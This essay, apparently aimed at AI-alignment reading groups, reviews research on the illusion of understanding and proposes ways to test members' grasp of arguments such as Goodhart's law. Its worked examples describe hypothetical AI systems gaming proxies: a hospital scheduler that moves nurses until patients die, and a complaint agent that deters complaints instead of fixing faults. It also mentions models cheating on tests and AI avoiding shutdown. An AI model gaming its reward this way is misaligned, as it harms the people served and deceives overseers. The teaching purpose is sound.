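*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether explaining a policy changes what people think of it. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including cap-and-trade and a national flat tax, then explained how two of them work. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Their positions also became more moderate. Among people who stated their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to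 3 (as extreme as possible). Some of them may have felt obliged to back down after writing a poor explanation, so the researchers had another group state their positions only after explaining. That group averaged 1.19.

The second experiment compared 47 people who explained how policies work with 65 who listed reasons for their position. People's ratings of their own understanding fell in both groups, but they fell less among those who listed reasons, where the drop came from people who couldn't think of any. Only the people who explained became more moderate. In the third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning for their side. Among those with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can list reasons by drawing on values, hearsay and general principles,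 which requires little knowledge, while explaining a mechanism makes them confront their ignorance.

The samples were small, and in the second experiment the difference in moderation between the two groups was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two preregistered replications of that experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the donation experiment, with 343. None of the key effects was significant. Explaining a policy didn't make people's positions less extreme or reduce their favoritism toward their own political side. Only one effect passed a "small telescopes" analysis, which tests whether the original study had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect of that size. But people still rated their understanding lower after explaining.

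Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong, using more controversial issues, and found that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. FORRT's replication atlas, in *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists both attempts as failures. That label fits Crawford and Ruscio's attitude results but leaves out the drop in rated understanding, which matters more to a discussion group.

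Asking members to explain can reveal a gap even if nobody's views become more moderate. A member may discover that she can't explain step 4 of the Goodhart argument and stay just as convinced of its conclusion, perhaps because she trusts people who say they can. So her unchanged confidence isn't a sign that the explanation went well. Asking her for reasons might even make her more confident. Crawford and Ruscio confirmed older findings that justifying a belief strengthens it, and Heath and Gonzalez found that people became more confident after building a rationale.

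### Why a lower rating doesn't locate the gap

Suppose that after explaining the Goodhart argument, a member lowers her rating of how well she understands it from 6 to 4. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that the lower rating means she has found a gap in her understanding of that argument.

In their second experiment, 327 people rated how well they understood six devices, such as a zipper, a helicopter and a sewing machine. Some then explained how one of the devices works, while the others copied out a paragraph describing a room. Everyone then rated all six again. People who had explained a device lowered their rating for it, but also for the devices they hadn't explained. Those who had copied the paragraph lowered their ratings too, by about half as much.

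The third experiment, with 264 people, kept the zipper and speedometer and added snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration. Ratings again fell in both groups, with a larger drop among people who had explained something. People thought they knew less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zipper.

Ratings also dropped among the people who copied a paragraph, so some of the drop comes from answering the same question twice. They may have reflected a little longer the second time, or assumed that the experimenters had a reason for asking again. Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment had no such group, so part of its drop of 0.37 may not have come from explaining. However, the effect of copying was very small and can't account for the whole drop.

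In the second experiment, there was borderline evidence that explaining a device lowered people's ratings for that device more than copying did. The evidence that it lowered their ratings for other devices was much stronger, partly because each person rated five of them, which averages out some noise. In the third experiment, people who explained how speedometers work rated their understanding of speedometers *higher* afterward and their understanding of everything else lower. The same happened with snow. Meyers and colleagues also describe an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings for unrelated things.

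Meyers and colleagues offer two accounts of this. Failing to explain one thing may make people doubt their understanding of others, or the illusion of explanatory depth may just be general overconfidence. Their experiments don't show which is right, but either way the group can't tell from a lower rating alone why it fell. The member's rating could have dropped from 6 to 4 because of a gap in step 4, because she found something hard to explain, or because she was asked the question twice. If she had also rated two other arguments, she might have lowered those ratings too, even for an argument she understands perfectly well. To find out what is missing, someone else has to read and mark her explanation, as Fisher and Keil's independent judges did with people's arguments.

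### Marking an explanation of Goodhart's law

Suppose an organizer asks members to explain step 4 in writing: why should a very high score on a proxy go with an outcome that people would find worthless or worse? One member gives a fluent answer:

"That's extremal Goodhart. The reward model is only a proxy, and under enough optimization pressure it diverges from the true goal at the extremes, like the Soviet factory that made tiny shoes."

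Another gives a mechanistic answer:

"Suppose a hospital lets an AI system assign its nurses and scores it on the number of operations, ignoring care after surgery. A nurse can do either job, so each hour the system moves from aftercare to the operating rooms raises the score. Moving the first few hours does little harm, because some nurses have time to spare. But the score gives the system no reason to stop. If it can move every hour, it will, and patients will die of infections after successful operations. This happens only if both jobs draw on the same hours and the system can move them. If aftercare had its own nurses, whom the system couldn't reassign, the score could rise without taking nurses from aftercare."

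Someone who understands Goodhart's law could have written the fluent answer, and nothing in it is clearly false. But it doesn't give a reason why the reward model and the goal would come apart, which was the question. A marker could give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria:

| Criterion | Fluent answer | Mechanistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal steps that lead from one to the next | 0: a claim that the two come apart, but no cause | 2: hours move, the score rises, patients go without care |
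| Conditions under which this happens | 1: "at the extremes", but of what? | 2: shared hours, and a system able to move them |
| A case where the explanation fails | 0: none | 2: aftercare with its own nurses |
| No undefined terms | 0: "extremal Goodhart", "proxy", "optimization pressure" | 2: ordinary words throughout |

To check the causal steps, the marker can ask "Why would that happen?" after each sentence and see whether the explanation answers it. The conditions and the failing case come from the definition of understanding, and requiring them also catches explanations that would fit any outcome. The last criterion guards against markers favoring jargon, as Cruz and Lombrozo's lay judges did when they gave higher scores to explanations that kept it. A marker should give no credit for a term by itself, but a member who uses "extremal Goodhart" and says what it means should lose nothing.

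Keeping the four marks separate is better than adding them up, because two members who both score 4 out of 8 can need different help. A member who gives the steps but no conditions may expect every measure to fail. Another who gives the conditions but no steps may have memorized a list of warnings.

Nobody has tested this scheme, but researchers have marked explanations in similar ways. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) scored students' answers about the circulation of blood against ideal answers the researchers had written, and gave partial credit. A marker in a discussion group should also write an answer before reading anyone else's. Otherwise, the marker may overlook a missing step, either because they know the argument well enough to fill it in without noticing or because they don't know it well enough to see that it's missing.

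For claims about systems that nobody has built, the marker can check only whether an answer is internally consistent. A member can therefore get full marks for explaining an argument that turns out to be wrong, so a group shouldn't treat the marks as evidence for the argument.

Step 4 also includes the judgment that people would find the outcome worthless or worse, which no mechanism can explain. Everyone agrees that patients dying of infections is bad. But if a member describes a future in which AI systems keep everyone comfortable and make all the important decisions, others may well disagree about how bad it is. The marker should then ask for reasons, because the question is about values.

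Some members will give reasons instead of mechanisms however the organizer phrases the question. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, a master's thesis by Yılmaz (2021), repeated Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment, this time with Turkish students. In one study, 102 students wrote answers when asked for step-by-step causal explanations of four policies, and 40 of them gave no mechanism for any policy. In both of the thesis's studies, asking for mechanisms did not lower students' ratings of their own understanding more than asking for reasons did. This is another sign that what people write matters more than how they rate themselves afterward.

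*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer an easier question than the one they heard. For example, a member might say that a reward model stands in for human raters, which explains what it is for. That is easier than explaining how training against it goes wrong. In Yılmaz's study, the students who gave a mechanism had also done better on three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, scoring 2.5 on average against 1.92. The other students may have known some of the mechanisms but written down the first thing that came to mind. Showing members an explanation of something unrelated, such as cap-and-trade, before they start would help, as would letting them try again if they give reasons instead of a mechanism.

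### Taking the word away

An older LessWrong exercise does part of the marker's job in advance. In the party game Taboo, a player must get teammates to guess a word without saying it or any of several related words on the card. Yudkowsky's post *Taboo Your Words* (2008) applies the rule to arguments. Two people who disagree about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound have to continue without the word "sound". One says that the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they find that they agree about the tree. The exercise would have shown Ana and Ben that they meant different things by "corrigible".

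For step 4, a group could ban "Goodhart", "proxy", "optimize" and "reward model". The member who gave the fluent answer would then have only the example of a factory that made tiny shoes, and would have to explain how it relates to AI. The hospital answer would not change, because it contains none of the banned words.

People can get around the ban by swapping one stock phrase for another. "The tails come apart" is a popular substitute for "extremal Goodhart" and explains no more, so someone has to be ready to ban it too. The exercise also enforces only the last of the four criteria. A member could replace "proxy" with "a measure that stands in for what we want", which is a good definition, and still not know why such a measure would fail. Once everyone has managed without the words, the group can go back to using them, since they save time.

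### Explaining as a way to learn

Even a member who gets a low mark may learn something from trying to explain. Chi and colleagues use the term "self-explaining" for learners working out what a text implies but doesn't state. In 1989 Chi and others watched eight college students study worked examples in physics. The four who later solved problems best averaged 82 percent correct and had offered 15.3 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46 percent and had offered 2.8. This could simply mean that better students explain more.

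In a 1994 experiment, Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth graders to explain each sentence of a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system, while 10 others read the passage twice. The scores of the students who explained rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 22 for the others. On the harder questions, which required students to infer information the passage left out, those who explained gained 22.6 points and the others gained 12.5.

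Chi and colleagues didn't count a paraphrase as an explanation. One student read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise and that the two sides pump blood to different places. The student said that the septum was like a wall, "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which neither sentence mentioned. Even good textbooks leave readers to supply many such connections, and Chi and colleagues think that spelling them all out would make the books ridiculously long. A reader of the LessWrong wiki's sentence about a powerful AI likewise has to supply step 4, and can restate the sentence without doing so.

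The students who explained also spent longer on the passage, a little over two hours on average compared with 66 minutes, and the experimenters asked them 22 times what some part of the system was for. The extra time and good questions could account for some of their advantage. But according to the British Psychological Society, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined many such experiments and found that prompting students to explain improved their results by 0.55 standard deviations on average.

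Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks that average down by what the students had to do. The effect was 0.68 when they had to explain something (12 studies), 0.42 when they had to justify something (20 studies), and 0.19 when they had to reflect on their own thinking (3 studies). With so few studies, the last effect could be due to chance. The results fit the idea that explaining a mechanism is more useful than giving reasons, but the comparison is rough because the studies also differed in their subjects, students and tests.

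It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017) combined experiments and found small to moderate gains on immediate tests, with larger gains when students had help producing good explanations. They found much less evidence of gains in ordinary classrooms or after a delay. A reading group is more like a classroom than a laboratory, and it wants members to remember step 4 next year. Fisher and Keil's graduates remembered having understood their subjects but not the details, which is a reason to ask for the explanation again later.

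Who does the explaining probably also matters. Chi and colleagues cite a review by Webb of 19 studies in which students learned mathematics or computer science in small groups. Students who gave detailed explanations tended to do better, but receiving them was seldom associated with better results. More able students may give more explanations, so this doesn't prove that giving them helps. But if it does, a senior member who explains step 4 to every new intake benefits more than the newcomers do, and it would be better to let them explain it to her.

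### When the marks mislead

A member who has memorized the hospital answer will get full marks. Once the answer has gone around the group a few times, a newcomer can learn it in ten minutes, as earlier newcomers learned the story about the shoes. The marker can't detect this from the text, because someone who understood the argument might have written the same words. An unfamiliar example is slightly better evidence of understanding than a familiar one, but the member may have read it somewhere else.

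Other members understand an argument but can't explain it well, like the people with tacit skill whom Ylikoski describes. Yılmaz describes an experiment by Lawson in which people had to add missing parts, such as the chain, to a drawing of a bicycle. Almost half got it wrong, and expert cyclists did no better than anyone else. Someone who trains AI models every day may similarly notice early that a score has stopped tracking quality, but explain the reason poorly. That explanation deserves a low mark, but the mark would be a bad guide to whom to ask for help with a training run.

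The mark may misjudge the explanation that members have in mind if they are working in a second language or get nervous when they speak. Chi and colleagues let their students draw diagrams and take notes, and when a student said something vague, the experimenter asked, "What do you mean?" A marker can do the same before giving a low mark. The question should not hint at the answer, because asking "Do you mean that the nurses can't be in two places at once?" supplies the missing step.

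## Does asking for predictions reveal the gap?

A marker can change the details of the hospital example to catch a member who has memorized the answer. Suppose the hospital employs forty nurses, and ten are enough to keep its only two operating rooms running day and night. The marker asks what the AI system will do now. An eleventh nurse in the operating rooms would not add any operations, so moving the other thirty would not raise the system's score. A member who knows why the system moved nurses in the original example can work this out, but one who repeats the memorized answer will say that the system moves every nurse it can and patients die of infections.

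This is a transfer question, one about a new case that nobody can answer by repeating the original explanation. It tests more than a restatement does because a member can memorize one explanation but not the answers to every variation on it. Slides from the American Association of Physics Teachers (AAPT) similarly define "functional understanding" as the ability to apply concepts and reasoning "to situations not explicitly memorized".

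### What physics students get wrong

Physics teachers have used such questions for decades. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test on force and motion that requires no calculation. In one question, a truck hits a car. The two exert equal forces on each other, but many students answer that the truck exerts more force because it is heavier. The other wrong answers on the test also come from common beliefs about motion, so a student's mistakes show the teacher what the student thinks. Most professors consider the questions trivial until they see their own students' scores.

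In ordinary Arizona high school classes, 612 students averaged 27 percent before the course and 48 percent after it. Guessing would give 20 percent. At Arizona State University, the average for 139 students rose from 52 to 63 percent. Hestenes and colleagues regard about 80 percent as the threshold for thinking about force as Newton did, and even the 186 students in Harvard's regular course averaged 77 percent at the end.

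They also interviewed 16 graduate students about buoyancy, and only two really understood it. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that an object floats because the pressure below it is greater than the pressure above. This is like saying "That's just Goodhart" in an alignment discussion without understanding the mechanism.

Hestenes and colleagues warn that students with only moderate scores may still get good grades on conventional tests. *Inductive Influence of Related Quantitative and Conceptual Problems* (Dukes and Pritchard, 2001) likewise reports that students can do well on standard calculations without understanding the concepts. The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur checked this in 1991 by putting two questions about electric circuits on the same exam. For one, students had to calculate a current and a voltage. For the other, they had to predict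 what would happen to the brightness of some bulbs when a switch closed. According to AAPT's *Active Learning and Interactive Lectures*, the average was 6.9 out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the bulbs. About half the students did about equally well on both, 39 percent did much better on the calculation, and 9 percent did much better on the bulbs.

The gap can also go the other way. In a course that focused on concepts, about 40 percent of students could rank bulbs by brightness but could not do a related calculation. So a group shouldn't assume that one type of question is inherently harder than another. People do better at what they have practiced, and members of an alignment group have mostly practiced stating arguments.

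Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, asked whether the way a course is taught makes a difference. Hake collected scores on the Force Concept Inventory and a similar earlier test from 62 courses with 6,542 students, and calculated each course's normalized gain,

*g* = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved. The 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures and routine problems, averaged 0.23. The 48 courses in which students discussed questions and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. A class that started at 40 percent would finish at about 54 percent with the first gain and 69 percent with the second.

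Teachers chose whether to send Hake their results, and those with disappointing results were less likely to do so, so the true difference may be smaller. Hake's survey also doesn't show that good problem solvers lack concepts. In the 30 courses that also reported scores on a separate problem-solving test, average scores on the two tests were strongly correlated (.91). But the problem-solving test required concepts too, and a course's average can hide students like the 39 percent at Harvard.

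Hake's result is encouraging for discussion groups, but the students in those courses soon found out whether their answers were right. Members who discuss what a future AI system will do don't get that feedback. Alignment also has no catalog of common mistakes like the one behind the Force Concept Inventory, so an organizer would have to collect wrong answers from members first.

### Predicting an AI system's decisions

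*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested people's understanding of an AI system that already exists. Participants saw 16 loan applications with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Colors showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. After exploring these explanations, participants described in writing how the model worked, predicted its output in eight new cases, and then saw how many they had got right. A supervisor guided 40 of them by video call, and 107 others took part online on their own.

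The supervised participants got an average of 2.85 predictions right and the online participants 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86. They had learned something, then, but not much. Their average ratings of their own understanding, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows:

| When participants rated themselves | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
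| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After making predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Making predictions did not lower the ratings. People who got five or six out of eight predictions wrong stayed about as confident until they saw the answers. Writing a description lowered the ratings only among supervised participants, who also spent more time on it. A group that asks for predictions therefore has to mark them and show members the results. Otherwise, the members who most need to learn may remain just as confident as before.

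Some of the poor performance is due to the model. It combined 100 decision trees, and the effect of one fact about a borrower could depend on the others. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that gender mattered too. Chromik and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever predict such models correctly. But level 7 on their scale meant understanding how important individual facts are and how they interact, so participants who gave high ratings had some warning of what they were claiming.

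### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Language models can also state an idea correctly and then fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models did worse when asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time when judging whether something was an example of the concept, where random guessing would be wrong half the time. They were wrong 40 percent of the time when writing an example, and 40 percent when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

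Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to Crimea. Their argument is about what makes any short test valid:

1. There are far too many possible questions about a concept for a test to ask them all.
2. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
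3. A test can therefore use a few questions that expose each of these misunderstandings. A person who answers all of them correctly has no common misunderstanding left, and so must understand the concept.
4. A language model may misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, which the questions were never meant to expose.
5. So a model can pass a test made for people without understanding the concept.

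"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines *f*\*(*x*) as 1 if *x* is a correct use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. Each test-taker has an interpretation *f* that may differ from *f*\*. A set of questions is a "keystone" if every human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere, so a person who answers them all correctly understands the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations that people actually have, but it extends to models if they misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

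The weak point is the choice of keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues mostly used a single definition, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students memorize definitions to pass exams, and that the researchers did not give people the same tasks for comparison. The objection is a good one, and it resembles Yudkowsky's example of the student with the password. If people can know a definition and misapply the concept, the definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues also added questions about examples to the keystone, but this only modestly improved the models' performance on further questions.

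The argument is more useful to a discussion group than the figures. A question is a good test only if the mistakes members actually make would lead them to the wrong answer. "What is Goodhart's law?" is a poor test because a member who expects every measure to become unreliable once it becomes a target will give the same answer as a member who knows when measures stay reliable.

The seven models are now well behind the best ones. More recent tests on other tasks suggest that the gap is smaller in stronger models but has not disappeared. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in people's lives. Every model scored higher on comprehending the situation than on working out what the person in it could do. The difference averaged 24 percent, but was only 5 percent for the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in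 LLMs* (2026) compares recognizing what somebody knows or believes with applying that knowledge. A Llama model was right 99.4 percent of the time when recognizing and 27.5 percent when applying. On other benchmarks the difference was small, and a Qwen model did better at one applied task than at the matching recognition task.

Newer evidence also makes it less clear that models err in ways people don't. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 models. People were right 71 percent of the time. Small changes in wording caused errors in both groups, and similar kinds of problem were hard for both. These were not the concepts Mancoridis and colleagues used, so both findings could be right. A group that uses a chatbot to mark members' answers should still test it on a few new cases first rather than rely on how well it defines the term.

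### Two questions on Goodhart's law

A group could try the following two questions. Nobody has tested them, and members may make mistakes other than the ones described here.

The first is about when a measure remains useful. A company has a language model write 10 answers to each user's question. A second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. The company now has the model write 1,000 answers to each question. Does the answer the user sees get better or worse, and how does its quality compare with its score?

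The chosen answer gets better, because answers with higher scores are still better on average and the company now has more answers to choose from. But choosing the highest score also favors answers whose scores are too high by mistake, and the largest of these mistakes are bigger among 1,000 answers. So the score exaggerates the chosen answer's quality more than before.

A fluent member will probably say that the answers will get worse because the score has become a target and is no longer a good measure. A better-read member may say that quality will rise and then fall, because that happens when developers train against a reward model for long enough. It does happen with many real reward models, but nothing in this case would make quality fall.

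Once the group has heard this answer, the organizer can change one condition. Suppose the scoring model also has a fault that gives about one answer in 10,000 an enormous score regardless of its quality. If the company has its model write a million answers to each question, the highest-scoring one will almost certainly be one of these, so it will be no better on average than an answer picked at random. This time the fluent member who predicted a decline is right, but the term "extremal Goodhart" may lead her to predict a disaster. The fault doesn't favor harmful answers, so the company has wasted its effort but is no worse off than if it had not chosen among the answers at all.

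The second question is about repairs. A telephone company trains an AI agent to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer doesn't complain again within a month. Repeat complaints fall by half, but engineers find that the agent isn't getting any more faults fixed. The company then discovers that it has been miscounting one complaint in twenty, so it corrects the count and trains the agent again. Will the agent now get more faults fixed?

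Counting complaints more accurately probably wouldn't help. The agent has found ways to prevent complaints without getting anything fixed, such as telling customers that repairs take six weeks or sending them to a form that is hard to find. It would earn just as much reward for these tricks if the count were accurate. The company could stop the agent from using them, or reward it for something that requires a repair, such as a line that passes a test the next day.

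The company has improved its count of complaints, but the problem is how complaints relate to faults. A merely fluent member might miss this and answer, "Yes, at least partly. Complaints were only a proxy, and the better the proxy, the less room there is for Goodhart." This sounds careful, and it would be right if the problem were miscounting.

Both questions have very few possible answers, so members should also give their reasons. Physics students interviewed about their choices on the Force Concept Inventory often gave wrong reasons for right answers. A member could correctly answer no to the second question because "a measure that has become a target never works", but the same reasoning would lead them to wrongly reject the line test too.

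### Predicting what an opponent would say

People can also predict other people. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its written answers from a person's. In Caplan's version, someone writes as if they held a view they reject. Judges who hold that view read the text along with others by genuine supporters and try to pick out the impostor. The writer passes if the judges do no better than chance.

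The test is hard to pass with a caricature like the one Barnett gave of MIRI's exchange with its critics. It also measures understanding separately from agreement. A member who rejects the Goodhart argument can show she understands it by writing a defense that its supporters accept as one of their own, and a member who believes the argument can do the same for Pope's objections.

Experiments suggest that people are worse at representing opposing views than they expect. Fisher and Keil's participants lowered their self-ratings after arguing for the position they opposed. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Graham, Nosek and Haidt had more than 2,000 Americans answer questions about morality as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. People on both sides exaggerated how much liberals and conservatives differ, and liberals exaggerated the most.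 Neither experiment was a full ideological Turing test, since nobody had to convince a judge that they held the opposing view. People who have spent years arguing with one another about AI may also do better.

But a member can pass the test through fluency alone. Someone who has read enough LessWrong posts can imitate their vocabulary and tone, and the judges may mistake this for conviction. So it would be better to ask the impostor and the genuine supporters a question that none of them has seen. In a test on the Goodhart argument, for example, they could all say how they would respond to the company with the faulty scoring model. The impostor would then have to work out what follows from the view. If the supporters disagree among themselves, though, the judges will have little basis for assessing the impostor's answer.

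### Turning a disagreement into forecasts

Two people who understand each other's arguments can still look for an event whose outcome they predict differently. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records on earlier questions. For eight weeks they discussed the risks and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer.

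According to the institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group's final median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

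The institute found some evidence that the two sides hadn't simply failed to understand each other. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. Their views were closer on the distant future, with medians of 40 and 30 percent for AI causing extinction or other severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. The study had only 22 participants, so it is weak evidence of what other worried people or skeptics think. But a group whose members disagree this much shouldn't assume that one side hasn't understood the argument, or that next year's results will decide who was right.

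Theories that disagree about powerful AI systems often make the same predictions about current ones. Suppose one member thinks training makes AI systems pursue reward itself, while another thinks it makes them pursue task completion by any means. Both will predict that next year's models will sometimes cheat on programming tests, so seeing this happen won't help settle their disagreement. They would need a case where the two goals lead to different behavior, such as one where a model could raise its recorded reward without working on the task.

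Some arguments are about systems nobody has built, so forecasts about today's models won't settle them. A group can still ask what such an argument implies for an imagined system, as in the two questions above. The answers test whether members understand the argument, but finding out whether it is true requires forecasts about real systems.

A good forecast can also be luck. Someone who tosses a coin on five yes-or-no questions has about a 3 percent chance of getting them all right. If ten members guess this way, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and the others may start to treat that member as an expert.

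Skill can also come without the right explanation, as it did for Newton with the dice. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) found that language models can have either one without the other. When the models chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns code into a running program, their choices worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. The reverse was true when they tuned the training of another model, by 30 points. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both cases. If members write down their reasons along with their forecasts, the group can at least check later whether things happened for those reasons.

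## Does deriving the argument again, alone, reveal the gap?

The reasons members write beside a forecast may come from an essay. Independent derivation is a stricter test. The organizer gives each member some premises, or only a problem, and asks them to work out the argument without the essay, the other members or a chatbot.

For the Goodhart argument, the organizer could hand out the first three steps, which end with a powerful system reaching cases where its proxy diverges from what people care about, and ask what follows about the outcome. A fluent member will write that it is a disaster, but that conclusion doesn't follow from those steps alone. A member who is really deriving the argument will get stuck there, which is part of a good answer. She then has to ask what else must be true for the outcome to be bad, which leads her to step 4.

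### Yudkowsky's deletion test

The idea is familiar in alignment discussion from Yudkowsky's *Truly Part Of You* (2007), which suggests asking of any belief whether you could regenerate it if you lost it. He begins with Drew McDermott's criticism of AI programs that stored ideas such as "happiness is a state of mind" as links between labels. McDermott advised programmers to replace a label with something like G1073 and see whether they still admired the program. Without the English words, nobody could tell whether a link was about happiness or hamburgers. Similarly, someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist told them would have to ask a physicist again if they forgot it.

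In Yudkowsky's example, a shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who knows only the routine won't know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble by accident, but anyone who could have invented the system would take it out.

The test gets stricter the more a person imagines forgetting. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove the Pythagorean theorem again if he forgot every proof of it. He is less sure that he would notice there was something to prove if he forgot the theorem too. A group member might likewise forget why Goodhart's law holds, forget the law but still know the problem it describes, or forget that there is a problem at all. A group can set exercises for the first two cases. The third is much harder to test, because asking the question reveals that there is something to notice.

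One commenter objected that labels usually appear in more than one sentence. Someone who remembers that waves produce interference patterns, and that light does too, can restore "light is waves" without knowing what a wave is. A fluent member knows plenty of sentences about Goodhart's law and could restore the slogan the same way, so the exercise must require more than the slogan.

Some knowledge can't be derived. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Truly Part Of You* pointed out that no model of reality would let a reader work out the commenter's first name. A member also couldn't work out from first principles that human raters tend to like long answers, so the organizer has to supply such facts.

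### Writing the list unprompted

In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the strictest version of the test to the whole field. He published 43 numbered points about why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone, and wrote that reading and agreeing with them could not make anyone a core alignment researcher. A core researcher had to be able to write the list from scratch, without prompting. He was sure some of his analysis was mistaken, but thought finding and fixing the mistakes took the same ability as writing the list.

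That last claim seems doubtful. Thornley found a gap in the arguments from coherence theorems without having invented them, and checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it. A reading group mostly needs people who can check arguments. The fact that nobody else had written such a list is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky allowed that some people might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up comprehensibly, and others may have had no reason to try.

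The most popular comment on "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" said that many other people could have written the list. When people asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't challenged anyone to do so, he set a similar task in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. He was writing a story in which a civilization works out how it would build a limited AI in an emergency. He asked readers to write their own principles for an AI that could carry out a single task without destroying the world, and gave them about a day before he published his. He had little faith in the exercise, writing that people don't like such tests and that he couldn't pass many tests that somebody else had built around things they found easy.

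Many readers tried it anyway. One spent about 40 minutes coming up with 15 principles, including tripwires, external watchdogs and a penalty for every step of reasoning, and somebody called it the best list so far. Another spent an hour or two thinking and up to an hour writing. This reader wanted the AI to fail early and informatively, confine its effects and its reasoning to one place and time, and make plans that people can understand, but admitted not knowing what Yudkowsky meant by "corrigibility", or whether he meant one coherent thing. A self-described total amateur spent an hour. Somebody else wrote with the help of an OpenAI language model, so that attempt would not count as an independent derivation.

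The summary in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* makes it possible to compare the readers' principles with Yudkowsky's. Several match quite closely:

| Yudkowsky's principle | A reader's version |
|---|---|
| Look for adequate solutions, never the best one | Get the task done with, say, 99 percent probability instead of maximizing the chance |
| Think in concepts that the operators can describe briefly | Use concepts that people can read, and keep plans simple |
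| Don't model other minds in accurate detail | Avoid reasoning about the user, other people or other strong agents |
| Learn only what the task requires | Keep what the AI learns from transferring to unrelated tasks |

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to have no conscious experience, and to be designed so that reversing a single sign could not make it work against everything people value. The two lists described above omit both ideas. But one reader described custom hardware, controlled networks and automatic power cuts in far more detail than Yudkowsky did.

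The matches are weaker evidence than they look that readers derived the principles independently. The challenge itself listed low impact, shutdownability, myopia (caring only about the near future) and quantilization (choosing at random among fairly good options instead of taking the best). Yudkowsky had already written about some of his other principles. One reader, who wrote a list before reading any of the other lists, said most of its points were obviously unoriginal. Unlike the participants in most experiments on understanding, these readers discuss alignment, but they chose to take part, timed themselves and could look at one another's answers.

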